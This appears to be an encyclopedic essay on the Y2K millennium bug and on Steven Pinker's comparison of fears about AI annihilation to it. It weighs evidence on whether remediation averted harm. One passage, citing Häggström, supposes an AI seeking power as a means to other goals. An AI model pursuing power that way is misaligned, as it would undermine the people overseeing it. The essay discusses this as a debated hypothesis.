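# The Y2K Comparison in Arguments Against AI Existential Risk

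## The millennium bug and what was feared

The Y2K bug, or millennium bug, was a fault in software that stored years as two digits and so could treat the year 2000 as 1900. During the 1990s, programmers, officials and journalists warned that it might stop banks, power supplies and air traffic control on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little broke when the date arrived. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was never that great.

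The disagreement matters to a newer one about artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers believe that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In 2018 the psychologist Steven Pinker called the fear of annihilation by AI a 21st-century version of the Y2K bug. Judging that comparison requires knowing what happened in the 1990s, and popular memory is not much help. "People remember the early hyperbolic warnings, and then people remember not much happening," the historian Zachary Loeb said in KSJD's *Y2K* (2024).

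### How the fault worked

The two-digit year goes back to punched cards. A standard card had room for only 80 characters, so leaving the "19" off every year saved space, and many early computer databases copied the card layout, as the computer scientist Steven Bellovin recalled to Columbia Engineering. Memory was also expensive, and almost nobody expected the programs to last. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Martyn Thomas (2017) quotes Alan Greenspan, who wrote such programs before he ran the US Federal Reserve, as saying it "never entered our minds" that they would survive more than a few years. (Thomas led Deloitte & Touche's Y2K services, so he has firsthand knowledge of the work and a stake in its reputation.) Memory later became cheap, but the two-digit year stayed because new systems had to exchange data with old ones.

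Suppose a program has to work out the age of someone born in 1950, an example from Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*:

- In 1999: 99 − 50 = 49, which is correct.
- In 2000: 00 − 50 = −50.

Calculations of elapsed time failed in the same way. A loan running from July 1998 to July 2005 lasts seven years, but 05 − 98 is −93, and a program that ignored the minus sign would charge 93 years of interest. Sorting failed because 00 comes before 99, which put the newest records where the oldest should be. A program checking whether an expiry date had passed would treat "00" as long gone. The British retailer Marks & Spencer is said to have turned away tinned meat for this reason in the late 1980s. Errors could start years before 2000, as soon as a program had to process a date beyond 1999.

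The effects of a wrong date varied widely. Some systems kept working because nothing they did depended on the date, and some crashed. Others stored the bad result and passed it along, so users might find the damage months later and have to hunt for its source. Loeb argues that engineers could seldom tell in advance how a given system would respond.

Some related date problems were less obvious. Programmers had often used "99" to mark the last record in a file. Some had also forgotten that 2000 was a leap year, since century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400.

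Embedded systems, the computers inside machines such as lifts, pumps and factory controllers, were harder still to check, and nobody knew how many depended on dates. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), a study for the US Commerce Department, explained the difficulty using a typical device that measures elapsed time by subtracting one clock reading from another, perhaps to control the flow through a pump. If the device is running at midnight, the first reading contains the year 99 and the second 00, so the interval comes out absurdly long or negative. If someone switches it on an hour later, both readings contain 00 and it may work perfectly.

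### How people repaired it

Remediation was the usual word for finding, repairing, replacing and testing systems with the Y2K bug before 2000. Programmers had three main methods.

The most thorough fix was to expand every year to four digits. This removed the ambiguity for good, but it meant changing programs, files and databases together, along with every system that exchanged dates with them. The Canadian programmer Peter de Jager pointed out that a single bank might have more than 50,000 programs, with the output of one used as input to the next.

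"Windowing" was cheaper. Programmers left the two-digit years in the data and added a rule for guessing the century from a cut-off year. If the cut-off is 20, then 00 to 19 mean 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 mean 1920 to 1999. The program then reads the birth year "50" as 1950 and the current year "00" as 2000, so it calculates the person's age as 50. But connected systems had to use the same cut-off, and the repair was temporary, because under this rule the year 2020 is read as 1920.

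Many organisations replaced their systems instead. Thomas says that suppliers liked to recommend replacement because it earned them more, and that customers often could not resist adding new features, which delayed projects and shortened testing.

Finding the dates and testing the repairs usually cost more than changing the code. Repairs could introduce new errors, and some experts told Brown and Campbell that testing took up to half the total cost. The railway company Union Pacific estimated 200,000 hours of work for its 12 million lines of code. Thomas puts the cost for mainframe software at $1 to $2 a line in 1996, falling to a few cents as automated tools improved, which made the job much easier for organisations that started late.

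Most organisations could not check every system, so they gave priority to mission-critical ones, those whose failure would stop the organisation from working or put people in danger. They left many of the others until later or until they failed.

### From Bemer to the government programmes

According to a timeline in Time, the American computer scientist Robert Bemer and 47 colleagues began lobbying in 1960 for four-digit years. In 1967 the White House told the National Bureau of Standards to settle the question, and the bureau, under pressure from the Pentagon, kept two digits.

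Loeb credits Bemer with the first published warning, in *What's the Date?* (1971), a four-page note in the *Honeywell Computer Journal* about the proper order for writing dates. A new American standard allowed users to shorten the year to two digits or even one, and the note advised "extreme caution" in doing so for mechanical processing. It did not mention the year 2000. Bemer did not warn explicitly about that year until 1979, when he wrote in the magazine *Interface Age* that a program using shortened years "may fail from ambiguity in the year 2000". He also tried and failed to get the US government to act, according to the Online Archive of California's *Guide to the Robert (Bob) Bemer papers*.

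The warning that people noticed was de Jager's article "Doomsday 2000", published in the trade magazine *Computerworld* in September 1993. De Jager later told IT World Canada that the headline was not his and that he had wanted to raise awareness so that somebody would fix the problem, though the article itself used the word "catastrophe". Managers were slow to respond. In a British survey of 535 organisations in May 1995, 70% of IT managers were fully aware of the problem, compared with 15% of senior managers, and only 8% of organisations had carried out a full audit. Accountants helped to change this, and by 1997 most audit firms had told clients that they would need assurances about their critical systems before approving the accounts.

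Governments made their largest public efforts in 1998 and 1999, although some had started earlier:

- In the United States, President Clinton set up a Council on Year 2000 Conversion in February 1998, with John Koskinen in the chair. The administration set a deadline of March 1999 for all federal mission-critical systems, according to Nextgov's *Clinton speaks out on Y2K* (1998). Congress passed one law to protect companies that shared information about the bug in good faith, and another to discourage frivolous lawsuits.
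- Britain had an awareness body, Taskforce 2000, from 1996. The Labour government elected in 1997 added a better-funded agency, Action 2000, and in 1998 allocated £70 million to help smaller businesses acquire the skills for repairs.
- Australia's federal government spent A$544 million, most of it on its own systems.
- In February 1999 the International Y2K Cooperation Center opened under the auspices of the United Nations, with World Bank money, to help countries share what they had learned.

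### What people predicted

Officials mostly spoke of what the bug might do. In a July 1998 speech on the bug, Clinton said that if nobody dealt with it, it might cause only "a rash of annoyances", but that it could also affect electric power. He called the solution "massive, painstaking and labor-intensive", according to Route Fifty's *President makes year 2000 stump speech* (1998), and promised that federal agencies would finish on time. In February 1999, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem used stronger language in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. It wrote that the bug could become a worldwide crisis and complained that national emergency planning had barely begun.

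Some professionals forecast much worse. One speaker at a British conference, quoted in The Independent, expected 10% of companies to go out of business. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* reports that Australian ministers saw estimates that up to half of governments and companies worldwide would suffer at least one mission-critical failure, at a total cost of up to $3.2 trillion. Edward Yardeni, an economist at Deutsche Bank, forecast a worldwide recession, mainly because he expected interruptions to the oil supply.

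Yardeni was unusual among economists. In May 1999 the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia surveyed 37 forecasters, who on average expected Y2K to add 0.3% to American output that year, as firms stocked up, and to subtract the same amount in 2000. By November, Brown and Campbell expected the bug to have no more than a "transient" effect on American growth. Engineers had also become less worried. In late 1998 and early 1999 they projected that 2 to 3% of embedded chips would fail, but after tests in the last months of 1999 they lowered the projection to 0.001%. Thomas was fairly confident that all would be well, since failures had not been multiplying as the date approached, but he still filled his baths with water.

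Experts therefore did not share a single prediction, and the date of a forecast matters a lot in judging it. The quiet January counted against Yardeni and the conference speaker much more than against people forecasting in November 1999, who had the results of the repairs and tests.

Survivalists and preachers made very different predictions. Gary North, a historian in the Christian Reconstructionist movement, called Y2K "the biggest problem that the modern world has ever faced", as Christianity Today reported, and about twenty other evangelical authors took a similar view. North forecast economic and social upheaval from 1999 onwards. The preacher Thomas Ice (2018) wrote in *Y2K Whimper and the New Millennium* that North expected 1.5 billion deaths, but Ice was an opponent who had written in August 1999 that the collapse would not happen because people were fixing the bug. Believers bought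 so much grain that one supplier was reportedly eight months behind on some products, and one website offered a survival dome for $7,000.

These groups read each other's work. One man preparing for the collapse told Christianity Today that de Jager's articles and North's website had helped convince him. De Jager himself had no survival supplies when a Toronto newspaper asked to photograph them, and he spent the night of 31 December on a flight to London to show that flying was safe.

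### The night and the bill

As midnight passed through the world's time zones, the power stayed on, planes flew and cash machines worked. The economist John Quiggin, who had been a public sceptic beforehand, writes in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that nobody in Australia or New Zealand, among the first countries to reach midnight, reported anything worse than a bus ticket machine printing the wrong date. "We expected we'd see more problems," Koskinen told reporters that morning (Nextgov, *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says*, 2000). Two months later, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem counted hundreds of reported faults in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), none of which had caused serious disruption. The committee added that the full number might never be known, because companies and countries had no incentive to report their failures.

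Nobody knows exactly what the work cost either. The estimates differ by a factor of two or more even for the same territory:

| Territory | Estimate | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about $100 billion, 1995–2001 | Brown and Campbell |
| United States | $134 billion | International Data Corporation, in the Senate Special Committee's final report |
| United States | $150–225 billion | Gartner Group, in the same report |
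| World | $200 billion | Koskinen, in Nextgov |
| World | $320 billion | International Data Corporation, in the Senate report |
| World | $300–500 billion | Thomas |
| Australia | A$12 billion | Official estimate, in Quiggin |

The American figure of $100 billion, which covers both government and business, is the best documented, but Brown and Campbell called the total "difficult to estimate" and produced it before the work was over. Thomas says his own worldwide range is not well evidenced. Quiggin suspects that the Australian total is too high, because the federal government was more systematic than most organisations and spent only a small fraction of that total. It is also unclear what counts as Y2K spending, and better records would not resolve this. A company that bought new computers in 1998 might have bought them in 2001 anyway, and it is not obvious how much of that purchase to include.

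The argument over what the spending had achieved started almost at once. Scientific American's *Y2What?*, written within days of the rollover, described disillusioned visitors to doomsday websites complaining of "media hype", and officials replying that the problem had been real and that they had averted it. The false-alarm reading is that Y2K would have done little harm even without most of the remediation. Quiggin, who holds a version of this view, accepts that the repairs prevented some minor problems but thinks most of the money was wasted. The averted-disaster reading is that Y2K did little harm because the remediation worked. Thomas takes this view, as did the Senate committee, which judged the spending necessary.

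## Pinker's comparison of AI doom to the millennium bug

Pinker holds a strong version of the false-alarm reading, and he was applying it to AI by 2015. That year the website Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. In his answer, *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) called fears of computers running amok "a waste of emotional energy" and the scenario "closer to the Y2K bug than the Manhattan Project". He did not discuss Y2K further in the essay.

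Pinker made the full comparison three years later in *Enlightenment Now*, which argues that human life has improved by most measures and can keep improving. He adapted part of its chapter on existential threats into an essay that the Canadian newspaper The Globe and Mail published on 24 February 2018.

### The passage and its setting

In the essay, Pinker argues that talk of doomsday does harm because false alarms can be dangerous, people can only worry about so much, and anyone who thinks humanity is finished has little reason to make sacrifices for it. Nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the bad endings, so when an expert gives a disaster a probability of 0.001, the number is "essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence". Pinker thinks such numbers tend to be too high because people overrate dangers they can easily picture, bad news weighs more with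 them than good, and commentators who spread fear look more serious than those who stay calm. He adds that doom is a very old theme, found in prophecies of the end of the world and in stories from Prometheus to Frankenstein, where people are punished for their technological pride.

Pinker cites Y2K as evidence that scientists and technologists are "by no means immune" to predicting doom. He explains the two-digit year and lists what people feared would happen at midnight: bank balances wiped out, lifts stuck between floors, incubators shutting off, planes falling from the sky, nuclear plants melting down and missiles leaving their silos. He calls these "the hardheaded predictions from tech-savvy authorities" and gives President Clinton as his example. He also quotes the preacher Jerry Falwell, who thought God might be using the bug to humble America.

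Pinker was in New Zealand that night, and he called his family to say nothing had happened. He compares the programmers who took credit for this to a salesman of elephant repellent. He says many countries and small businesses that had done nothing to prepare had no problems either. He concludes that the threat was "barely more serious than the lettering on the sidewalk prophet's sandwich board".

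Several paragraphs later, Pinker writes, "Some threats strike me as the 21st-century version of the Y2K bug," and gives the possibility that AI will annihilate us as his example. He separates these from overpopulation and resource shortages, which he thinks are less fanciful but already shrinking, and from climate change and nuclear war, which he thinks are real and nowhere near solved.

The book has the same Y2K passage almost word for word. Phil Torres, a writer on existential risk, reproduced it in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* (2018), and the differences are small, such as the format of dates and "though" for "although". *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, confirms that the book also has the line about a 21st-century version of the Y2K bug. But the book adds an important footnote and argues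 against AI risk at much greater length than the essay.

### The argument step by step

Pinker does not set his argument out formally. Reconstructed, it runs roughly like this:

1. In the 1990s, computer experts and well-informed authorities predicted a catastrophe.
2. The date came and nothing serious happened.
3. Countries and businesses that had not prepared were also fine, so the repairs do not explain the calm.
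4. The fear fitted an old story in which people are punished for their technological pride, which helps to explain why so many believed it.
5. So people, technologists included, are prone to delusions of technological apocalypse.
6. The fear that AI will annihilate us may be another such delusion.

The premise about expert predictions is partly right. Survivalists were not the only people who predicted the horrors Pinker lists. In June 1998 Senator Christopher Dodd warned that "you wouldn't want to be in an airplane", a lift or a hospital. Retro Report used a news clip of the warning in its short documentary *Y2K: Much Ado About Nothing?*. But Clinton is the only authority Pinker quotes, and Clinton said that this was not a summer film where you could close your eyes during the scary part. That is a call for urgency, not a prediction that planes would fall. By late 1999 economists and engineers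 mostly expected little disruption, so the premise fits 1998 better than the eve of the rollover.

Pinker's argument depends most on the claim that those who did not prepare were fine too. Without it, the quiet New Year cannot show that the fear was a delusion, because anyone who trusted the repairs would also have expected a quiet New Year. Pinker gives this claim half a sentence and names no country or business. There is a good deal of evidence on whether the claim is true, and if it is false, the argument fails whatever is true of AI.

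The old story about punished pride can explain why people might accept a bad warning, but it cannot show that a warning is bad. Torres makes this objection, arguing that religious prophecies and scientific warnings may sound alike, since both are calls to beware, but rest on completely different grounds. Pinker would presumably agree in some cases, since he thinks climate change is real even though it fits the story about as well as anything does.

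### Illustration, base rate or refutation

How much the Y2K comparison proves depends on its purpose. One good example is enough to illustrate a bias. If capable engineers once wrongly convinced themselves that a technological apocalypse was coming, then technical skill doesn't protect against that mistake, and their next warning deserves a careful check. Pinker explicitly uses the comparison this way. He writes that the panic "reminds us that we are vulnerable to techno-apocalyptic delusions", and adds in the same sentence that it "does not mean that all warnings of potential catastrophes are false alarms".

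Even this modest use of Y2K depends on its having been something close to a false alarm. If the repairs prevented serious failures, the engineers who called for them were right. Plenty of other people were still deluded about Y2K, but they were mostly survivalists and preachers, and Pinker needs an example of deluded technologists.

More ambitiously, the Y2K comparison could be used to supply a base rate, the share of similar past cases that turned out a certain way. If 19 out of 20 comparable warnings had been false, that would be a reason to doubt the next one before looking at its details. Y2K alone cannot supply a base rate, because it is one case and Pinker picked it knowing how it had ended. That would take a list of warnings chosen by a rule that ignores the outcome, so that it also includes warnings that proved true.

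Pinker mentions other failed warnings, including the supposed "missile gap" with the Soviet Union and repeated predictions that resources would run out, but he never counts the successes and failures. To do so, he would have to decide how to classify the ozone hole, which he lists among the global challenges the world has dealt with. The worst did not happen, yet he plainly does not regard the warning as a mistake.

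To refute the warning about AI, the comparison would have to show that whatever made Y2K harmless makes AI harmless too. On Pinker's account, Y2K was harmless because few programs both contained the bug and calculated much with the current year. That explanation concerns old software and has no bearing on how a highly capable AI would behave, and Pinker does not claim that it does. When he calls AI annihilation a new Y2K bug, he states his conclusion before giving his reasons for it.

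Those reasons have nothing to do with Y2K. Pinker first argues that intelligence is not a drive to dominate. Natural selection produced both in humans, but a designed intelligence need not want power. He also argues that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would not give it control of the world untested, and that an AI clever enough to rewire brains would not wreak havoc by misunderstanding what they wanted. In *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2019) says Pinker keeps missing a reply based on the difference between final and instrumental goals, which is that an AI with no desire for power as such could still seek it as a means to almost any other goal.

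Pinker has also made this case without the comparison. Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), which draws its material from *Enlightenment Now*, contains both arguments at length and never mentions Y2K. His main case about AI therefore doesn't depend on whether Y2K was a real disaster averted or a false alarm.

Pinker's reasons for being relaxed about AI don't fit well with his view of Y2K. In 2015 he wrote that "we have a long time to plan for this", that roboticists would obviously build in safeguards, and that humans would be "wielding the screwdriver at every stage". He also called progress in AI "hype-defyingly slow", which is no longer a fair description. When the biologist Jerry Coyne asked him about Torres's criticisms, Pinker replied in an email that Coyne published on Why Evolution Is True as *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now*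 (2019). In it he complained of people who imagine a dangerous AI without safeguards and then point out that safeguards are necessary, to which he answered, "Well, yes; that's the point."

On this view, AI will be safe largely because people will work to make it safe, which is much closer to the averted-disaster reading of Y2K. Pinker could answer that ordinary engineering will be enough for AI, without apocalyptic talk or a special effort costing hundreds of billions of dollars. That is a reasonable position, but it makes the disagreement one about how much work AI safety needs, and calling the fear a new Y2K bug does not settle that.

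### Dividing by zero

Pinker gives his past experience programming in assembly language, a notation close to the machine's own instructions, as a reason he was sceptical about the millennium bug at the time. But his technical account is shaky. He supposes that a program would crash because it divided some number by the difference between the current year and 1900. With the year stored as 00, that difference is zero, and dividing by zero is a well-known cause of crashes. He adds that nobody ever made clear why a program would do this division.

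It would indeed be a strange thing to do, but most of the trouble came from subtracting one date from another or checking which of two dates was earlier. Communications of the ACM's *Practical Programmer* gives two examples from the rollover itself. Some cash machines looked four days ahead and refused service when those four days ran past the end of the century. A video shop's system treated a tape as having been out since 1900 and set the late fee at $91,250, which is exactly $2.50 a day for a hundred years of 365 days. Neither fault requires division by zero, and the video shop's program did not crash.

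A program on Pinker's laptop displayed the date as "Jan. 1, 19100", probably because it counted the years since 1900 and printed the result, 100, after a fixed "19".

Pinker says that very few programs both contained the bug and "performed furious arithmetic on the current year". But a single subtraction was enough to make a program with the bug go wrong, and software for payrolls, loans and insurance routinely subtracts dates. Much more business software was exposed than his description suggests, though we cannot infer from this how much harm the bug would have done if no one had fixed it.

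Pinker's claim about embedded systems is better supported. He says that "very few" embedded chips needed fixing, and Torres objects that the Retro Report narrator says only that "most" did not. Torres is right that these claims differ, but the tests of late 1999 led engineers to expect almost no chip failures, so Pinker's wording is closer to what they found.

His account also leaves out failures that nobody would notice at midnight. John Koskinen, who led the American government's effort, told Retro Report that the easily understood risk was that a system would stop, and that "the more insidious risk" was that it would keep running with bad data. A working telephone in New Zealand at midnight is evidence about whether systems stopped, but very little evidence about whether records were corrupted. Pinker could have used better evidence, because the Senate committee had still found no serious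 disruption two months later.

### What critics said about the passage

Torres responded to the Y2K passage almost sentence by sentence. The main complaint concerns that footnote, which refers to a 407-word New York Times article, "Revisiting Y2K: Much Ado About Nothing?", that accompanied the Retro Report video. Torres says that much of Pinker's account follows these two sources closely. The video's transcript supports this, since it includes Clinton's line about summer films, Falwell's remark, and the comparison with replacing every bolt in every bridge.

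Pinker left out the parts of his sources that weakened his case. The Times article asks whether Y2K was "just a huge goof" and concludes that it was not, because although a lot was overblown, there were also "legitimate concerns". The video's narrator reports the Senate's finding that government and industry had averted a crisis, and one research group's estimate that they had overspent by nearly 30%, which is a much milder criticism than Pinker's. Koskinen, who ran the programme and so is not a neutral witness, also says that the tests developed for Y2K allowed American financial markets to reopen within a week of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Torres calls the sources balanced and Pinker's use of them one-sided, and on this evidence the charge is fair.

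The sourcing has two further problems that Torres does not raise. Pinker writes that "a hundred billion dollars was spent worldwide", but in the video $100 billion is the Senate's figure for American government and industry. Worldwide estimates start at about twice that, so the error weakens Pinker's own argument by understating the supposed waste. More seriously, the video does not mention countries or businesses that skipped the repairs and came to no harm, and the book's Y2K passage has no other footnote.

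Torres quotes that claim in full but does not answer it either. Evidence that officials believed they had averted a crisis does not rebut the argument that no crisis occurred even where nobody had tried to prevent one. Torres concludes cautiously that from "one legitimate perspective" Y2K was no delusion, that there is still a debate about how many of the measures were necessary, and that fanatics did exploit the fear.

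Other critics of the chapter did not respond to the comparison. Häggström calls the chapter "jam-packed with bad scholarship" but does not mention Y2K. *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow* includes the Y2K line in a summary of Pinker's views but then discusses other points, including his remark that the way to deal with a "Doomsday Computer" is not to build one. It replies that people might create such a system inadvertently.

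In his email to Coyne, Pinker defended his arguments about AI and his use of quotations, and said that most AI researchers dismiss the threat. He did not return to the Y2K comparison. It is the part of the book with the weakest sourcing, and the one detailed reply to it missed its main premise.

### Later versions

Other people have repeated the comparison more bluntly than Pinker made it. Within days, the trade magazine Becker's Hospital Review covered his essay under a headline calling AI fear-mongering "the Y2K of the 21st century". Pinker had written that some threats "strike me" that way. The article, *Harvard psychologist* (2018), includes his caveat about other warnings in its fifth paragraph, but the headline omits it.

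A similar comparison appears in *Possible Minds* (2019), a collection of essays on AI edited by John Brockman. The introduction to Pinker's contribution says that disaster scenarios always find an audience, then lists ten examples. Five are the Y2K bug and fears of overpopulation, dwindling resources, nuclear bombs in suitcases and a "grey goo" of tiny machines. The other five come from myth and fiction, among them Pandora, Frankenstein and HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The list looks more like a base rate than the essay did, which had mainly one case, but the myth of Pandora was not a forecast and so cannot count as a failed one. The list also includes no warnings that proved correct.

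The list is part of the editor's introduction. Pinker never mentions Y2K in the essay itself, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, though he does say that the course of events has "repeatedly refuted" dark predictions about technology. He argues that the prophets ignore society's norms and institutions. He points out that deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the early 20th century, because governments and engineers learned from accidents and changed rules and designs. This argument is more interesting than the one about delusion, and it is consistent with some warnings having been right when made but failing as predictions because somebody acted.

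## Evidence that repairs prevented serious failures

Engineers found the Y2K bug in machines that people depended on, and some of the faults they missed did real damage. These cases are the best support for the view that repairs averted a disaster, and Pinker's critics could have cited them in reply to him.

Cases of Y2K faults differ in how much they show about what would have happened without repairs. Some show only that a fault existed. Others also show that it would have done harm, and a few show that the harm would have spread beyond the organisation that owned the system. People feared failures that would spread, so a long list of faults that each affected one company doesn't show that a disaster was coming.

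### Setting the clocks forward

The most direct test was to set a system's clock to the last minutes of 1999 and wait. Chrysler did this in mid-1997 at its assembly plant in Sterling Heights, Michigan, after stopping production. The security system shut down, so nobody could enter or leave, and the time clocks failed, so the company could not have paid its workers. Thomas takes the story from the International Y2K Cooperation Center, which was quoting Chrysler's chairman, Robert Eaton. Redmond Channel Partner's *Get Your Embedded Systems Ready for Y2K* (1999) told the same story in February 1999, so it was not invented after the rollover to justify the spending. The fault would have cost Chrysler money, but staff would have noticed a locked plant immediately, and the story doesn't include how many plants passed.

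Thomas also reports that in mid-1998, staff at a Swedish nuclear utility set the clocks in a reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, expecting nothing to happen. The computers failed to recognise the date and shut the reactor down. Thomas doesn't name the plant, and his only reference is a web page that he also cites for several other cases. The test is plausible, because other utilities ran similar ones. Europhysics News (1999) reports that Tokyo Electric moved the clocks forward that April at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, during the annual shutdown of the first Japanese reactor with entirely digital control and safety systems. If the Swedish story is true, the fault would have stopped the reactor from generating electricity. It is not evidence that a nuclear accident would have followed, since shutting down is normally the safe response to a computer failure.

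Other accounts give even less detail. According to EBSCO's *Y2K "Crisis"*, an American missile warning system malfunctioned in a 1993 test when its clock was set forward. The head of the Y2K project at London's Millennium Dome told Thomas that so many error messages appeared there at the simulated midnight that they ran off the screen before anyone could read them. The messages show that even a new building could have many faults, but not how many of those faults mattered.

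Reports of Y2K test failures needed checking even at the time. In February 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem complained that internet rumours of massive test failures had turned out to be "gross misstatements", and that companies worried about their image played down real problems.

### Counting the systems that passed

Kraft's tests of its food factories are more informative, because the company counted the machines that passed as well as those that failed. It tested 832 programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that run production lines. About 10% of them, or 83, used dates at all, and 4% of those had faults that would matter in 2000:

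832 × 0.10 × 0.04 ≈ 3.3

About three of Kraft's controllers, or one in 250, were faulty. The faults were in a subtraction routine and in the handling of the leap day. Kraft classed every controller as a mission-critical system because an unmonitored line might undercook food. If a controller failed, the company would have to stop that process and destroy any food it was unsure about.

The repairs therefore probably kept about three of Kraft's production lines from stopping. Those stoppages would have been a real loss for the company, but they would not have come close to causing a food shortage. Kraft had to test about 829 sound controllers to find the three bad ones, which helps explain why remediation cost so much.

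Other estimates were much higher. Thomas cites a brochure from Action 2000, the British government's Y2K agency, that put the failure rate at around 5% for embedded systems in general and 15% in manufacturing. Part of the gap may come from what counted as failing, because a machine could fail a compliance test by displaying the wrong year and still do its job. Controllers like Kraft's were also relatively safe. In Control Engineering's *Year 2000*, an analyst at the Gartner Group said most had not used real-time clocks until recently. He expected more trouble from "smart" instruments that used a clock to schedule their own recalibration.

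In December 1998, the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, brought together more than 40 interested parties, including companies, unions and safety experts. The board's *Year 2000 Issues* (1999) reported that nobody had yet found a Y2K fault that could cause a catastrophic chemical accident by itself.

One of the companies, Rohm and Haas, reported that about 5 to 7% of its supporting equipment, such as fire detection and waste treatment systems, needed repairs, typically a PC upgrade. It had found one "catastrophic" failure in the systems that controlled its chemical processes. This presumably means that a control system stopped working, since the board knew of no fault that could by itself cause a catastrophic accident. Some of the other faults were so minor that the company didn't plan to fix them.

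The US Food and Drug Administration had identified 4,053 high-risk medical products, but a Mr De Coursey told the NZ Herald that he had found no equipment in Auckland's hospitals that threatened patients. Most of the faulty devices just needed someone to reset the date.

People who kept count found a small number of real faults, most of them minor. These counts come mainly from large organisations that were already taking the bug seriously. The chemical experts agreed that small and mid-sized firms were the main danger, but had little information about those firms.

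### Faults that engineers found and repaired

Thomas lists other faults that people found before 2000, and his endnotes give the origin of each story:

| Fault | Expected effect | Origin of the story |
|---|---|---|
| Rapier anti-aircraft missiles | The equipment that activates the missiles would not have worked | The Times, December 1998, reporting an admission by the Ministry of Defence |
| Visa card terminals | About 10% could not handle cards expiring after 1999 | The Times, January 1997, and MSNBC |
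| BP oil platforms | "Significant disruption" | The consultants who found the error, who worked for Thomas |
| Ships | Loss of steering, and failure of fire detection | A web page reporting findings by the US Coast Guard |

The Rapier case is fairly strong evidence because the ministry was admitting an embarrassing weakness in its own equipment. The fault would have disabled a weapon that Britain might have needed, but it would have done harm only if an enemy had attacked before the army noticed it.

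The BP story is much weaker evidence. BP reportedly told the consultants that finding this one error justified its whole Y2K programme, but Thomas does not explain what the error was, and he heard about it from the consultants BP had paid to look for it. World Oil (1998) wrote that an offshore platform might contain 10,000 or more embedded chips, some of them under water. That makes a hidden fault plausible but does not confirm that this one was dangerous.

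Visa's terminals provide the best evidence of the four, because the fault was already rejecting customers' cards and many businesses shared it. Visa estimated that 1.3 million outlets worldwide, about 40,000 of them in Britain, could not process a card with the expiry date "00". It asked banks to stop issuing such cards for a while, and then prepared to fine banks whose systems still failed. (Thomas gives the maximum fine as £10,000 a month, but the figure in the article he quotes is £100,000.) Holding back the cards could only delay the problem, since by 2000 nearly every valid card would expire in 2000 or later. If nobody had repaired the terminals, about a tenth of them would have refused most customers' cards.

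### Failures before 2000

Some systems failed before anyone repaired them, which shows directly that their faults could do harm. In the last days of December 1999, card machines made by Racal and supplied by the bank HSBC began rejecting cards in British shops. When processing a payment, the machines looked four working days ahead, which took them into 2000. Retailers claimed $5 million in lost sales. *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (Willemssen, 2000), testimony to Congress by a director of the US General Accounting Office, cited the British government's millennium centre, which said that the problem affected about 5% of the card terminals supplied by banks. The problem was largely resolved by the morning of 30 December.

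The harm reached thousands of shops but lasted only a few days. It happened almost three years after Visa had threatened fines, so even a known fault in an important system could remain unfixed until the last week.

A leap-year bug did physical damage at a New Zealand aluminium smelter on 31 December 1996. Every pot line (a row of the cells in which the metal is made) stopped because the control software could not cope with the 366th day of the year. IndustryWeek's *The Real Year 2000 Nightmare* puts the damage at more than NZ$1 million. Thomas quotes a garbled version that places the smelter in Western Australia. It adds that a sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, and that staff there avoided a shutdown by switching to manual control after they heard the news.

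This failure was not an example of the Y2K bug, because the two-digit year did not cause it. But it does show that a small date error could stop a large plant without warning and threaten two plants on the same night. The Tasmanian staff needed only a warning to prevent the failure at their plant.

In IndustryWeek's *Far from the madding code*, the software researcher Capers Jones told a story about a fault that spread between machines at a pharmaceutical company. The company had equipment that automatically discarded expired products, and it had connected its machines so that they would act on each other's dates. One machine stamped "00" on new products. The stamp looked harmless, but machines further down the line misread it, which caused trouble elsewhere in the factory.

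There were certainly many more early failures than these. The Senate committee cited a survey by the consultancy Cap Gemini in which the share of large American companies reporting Y2K problems rose from 7% in December 1997 to 37% in March 1998. A manager at Ernst & Young told the committee about faulty orders, failed supply channels and incorrect invoices. Both firms sold consulting services, however, and a problem reported in the survey could be anything from a misprinted date to a stopped factory.

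### Failures that got through

The clearest comparison between repaired and unrepaired systems comes from the first days of January 2000. More than 7,000 small American merchants and mail-order businesses had not upgraded their electronic card-processing systems, although the vendor said it had told its customers in February 1999 that they needed to. According to Willemssen, these systems made over 470,000 duplicate charges after 1 January. The card companies stopped settling payments for these merchants until they upgraded.

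This case comes close to an experiment, because the failures occurred among businesses that had skipped a repair available to everyone using the product. It shows that the repair mattered and that skipping it harmed the businesses' customers. Some of the harm was easy to reverse, and by 26 January the card companies had corrected the vast majority of the duplicate charges.

Medicare, the American health insurance programme mainly for older people, had a similar problem. Willemssen reported that in the first two weeks of January, one of its contractors received about 11,000 claims dated 1900 or 2099. Officials traced most such claims to doctors, hospitals and other providers who had not upgraded. Medicare told its data centres to return these claims, so providers had to correct the dates to be paid.

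The worst harm to individuals happened in Britain, where nine hospitals used a pathology system called PathLAN. It had worked for ten years but began miscalculating women's dates of birth in January 2000. A mother's age affects her chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome, so the error gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong prenatal screening results, including women who belonged in the high-risk group but were told they needed no further tests. According to Thomas, who cites The Guardian, the error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies born with Down's syndrome.

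PathLAN is an example of what Koskinen called the more insidious risk, a system that keeps running with bad data. Repairs may well have removed other errors of this kind, but nobody knows how many, or how many would have caused comparable harm.

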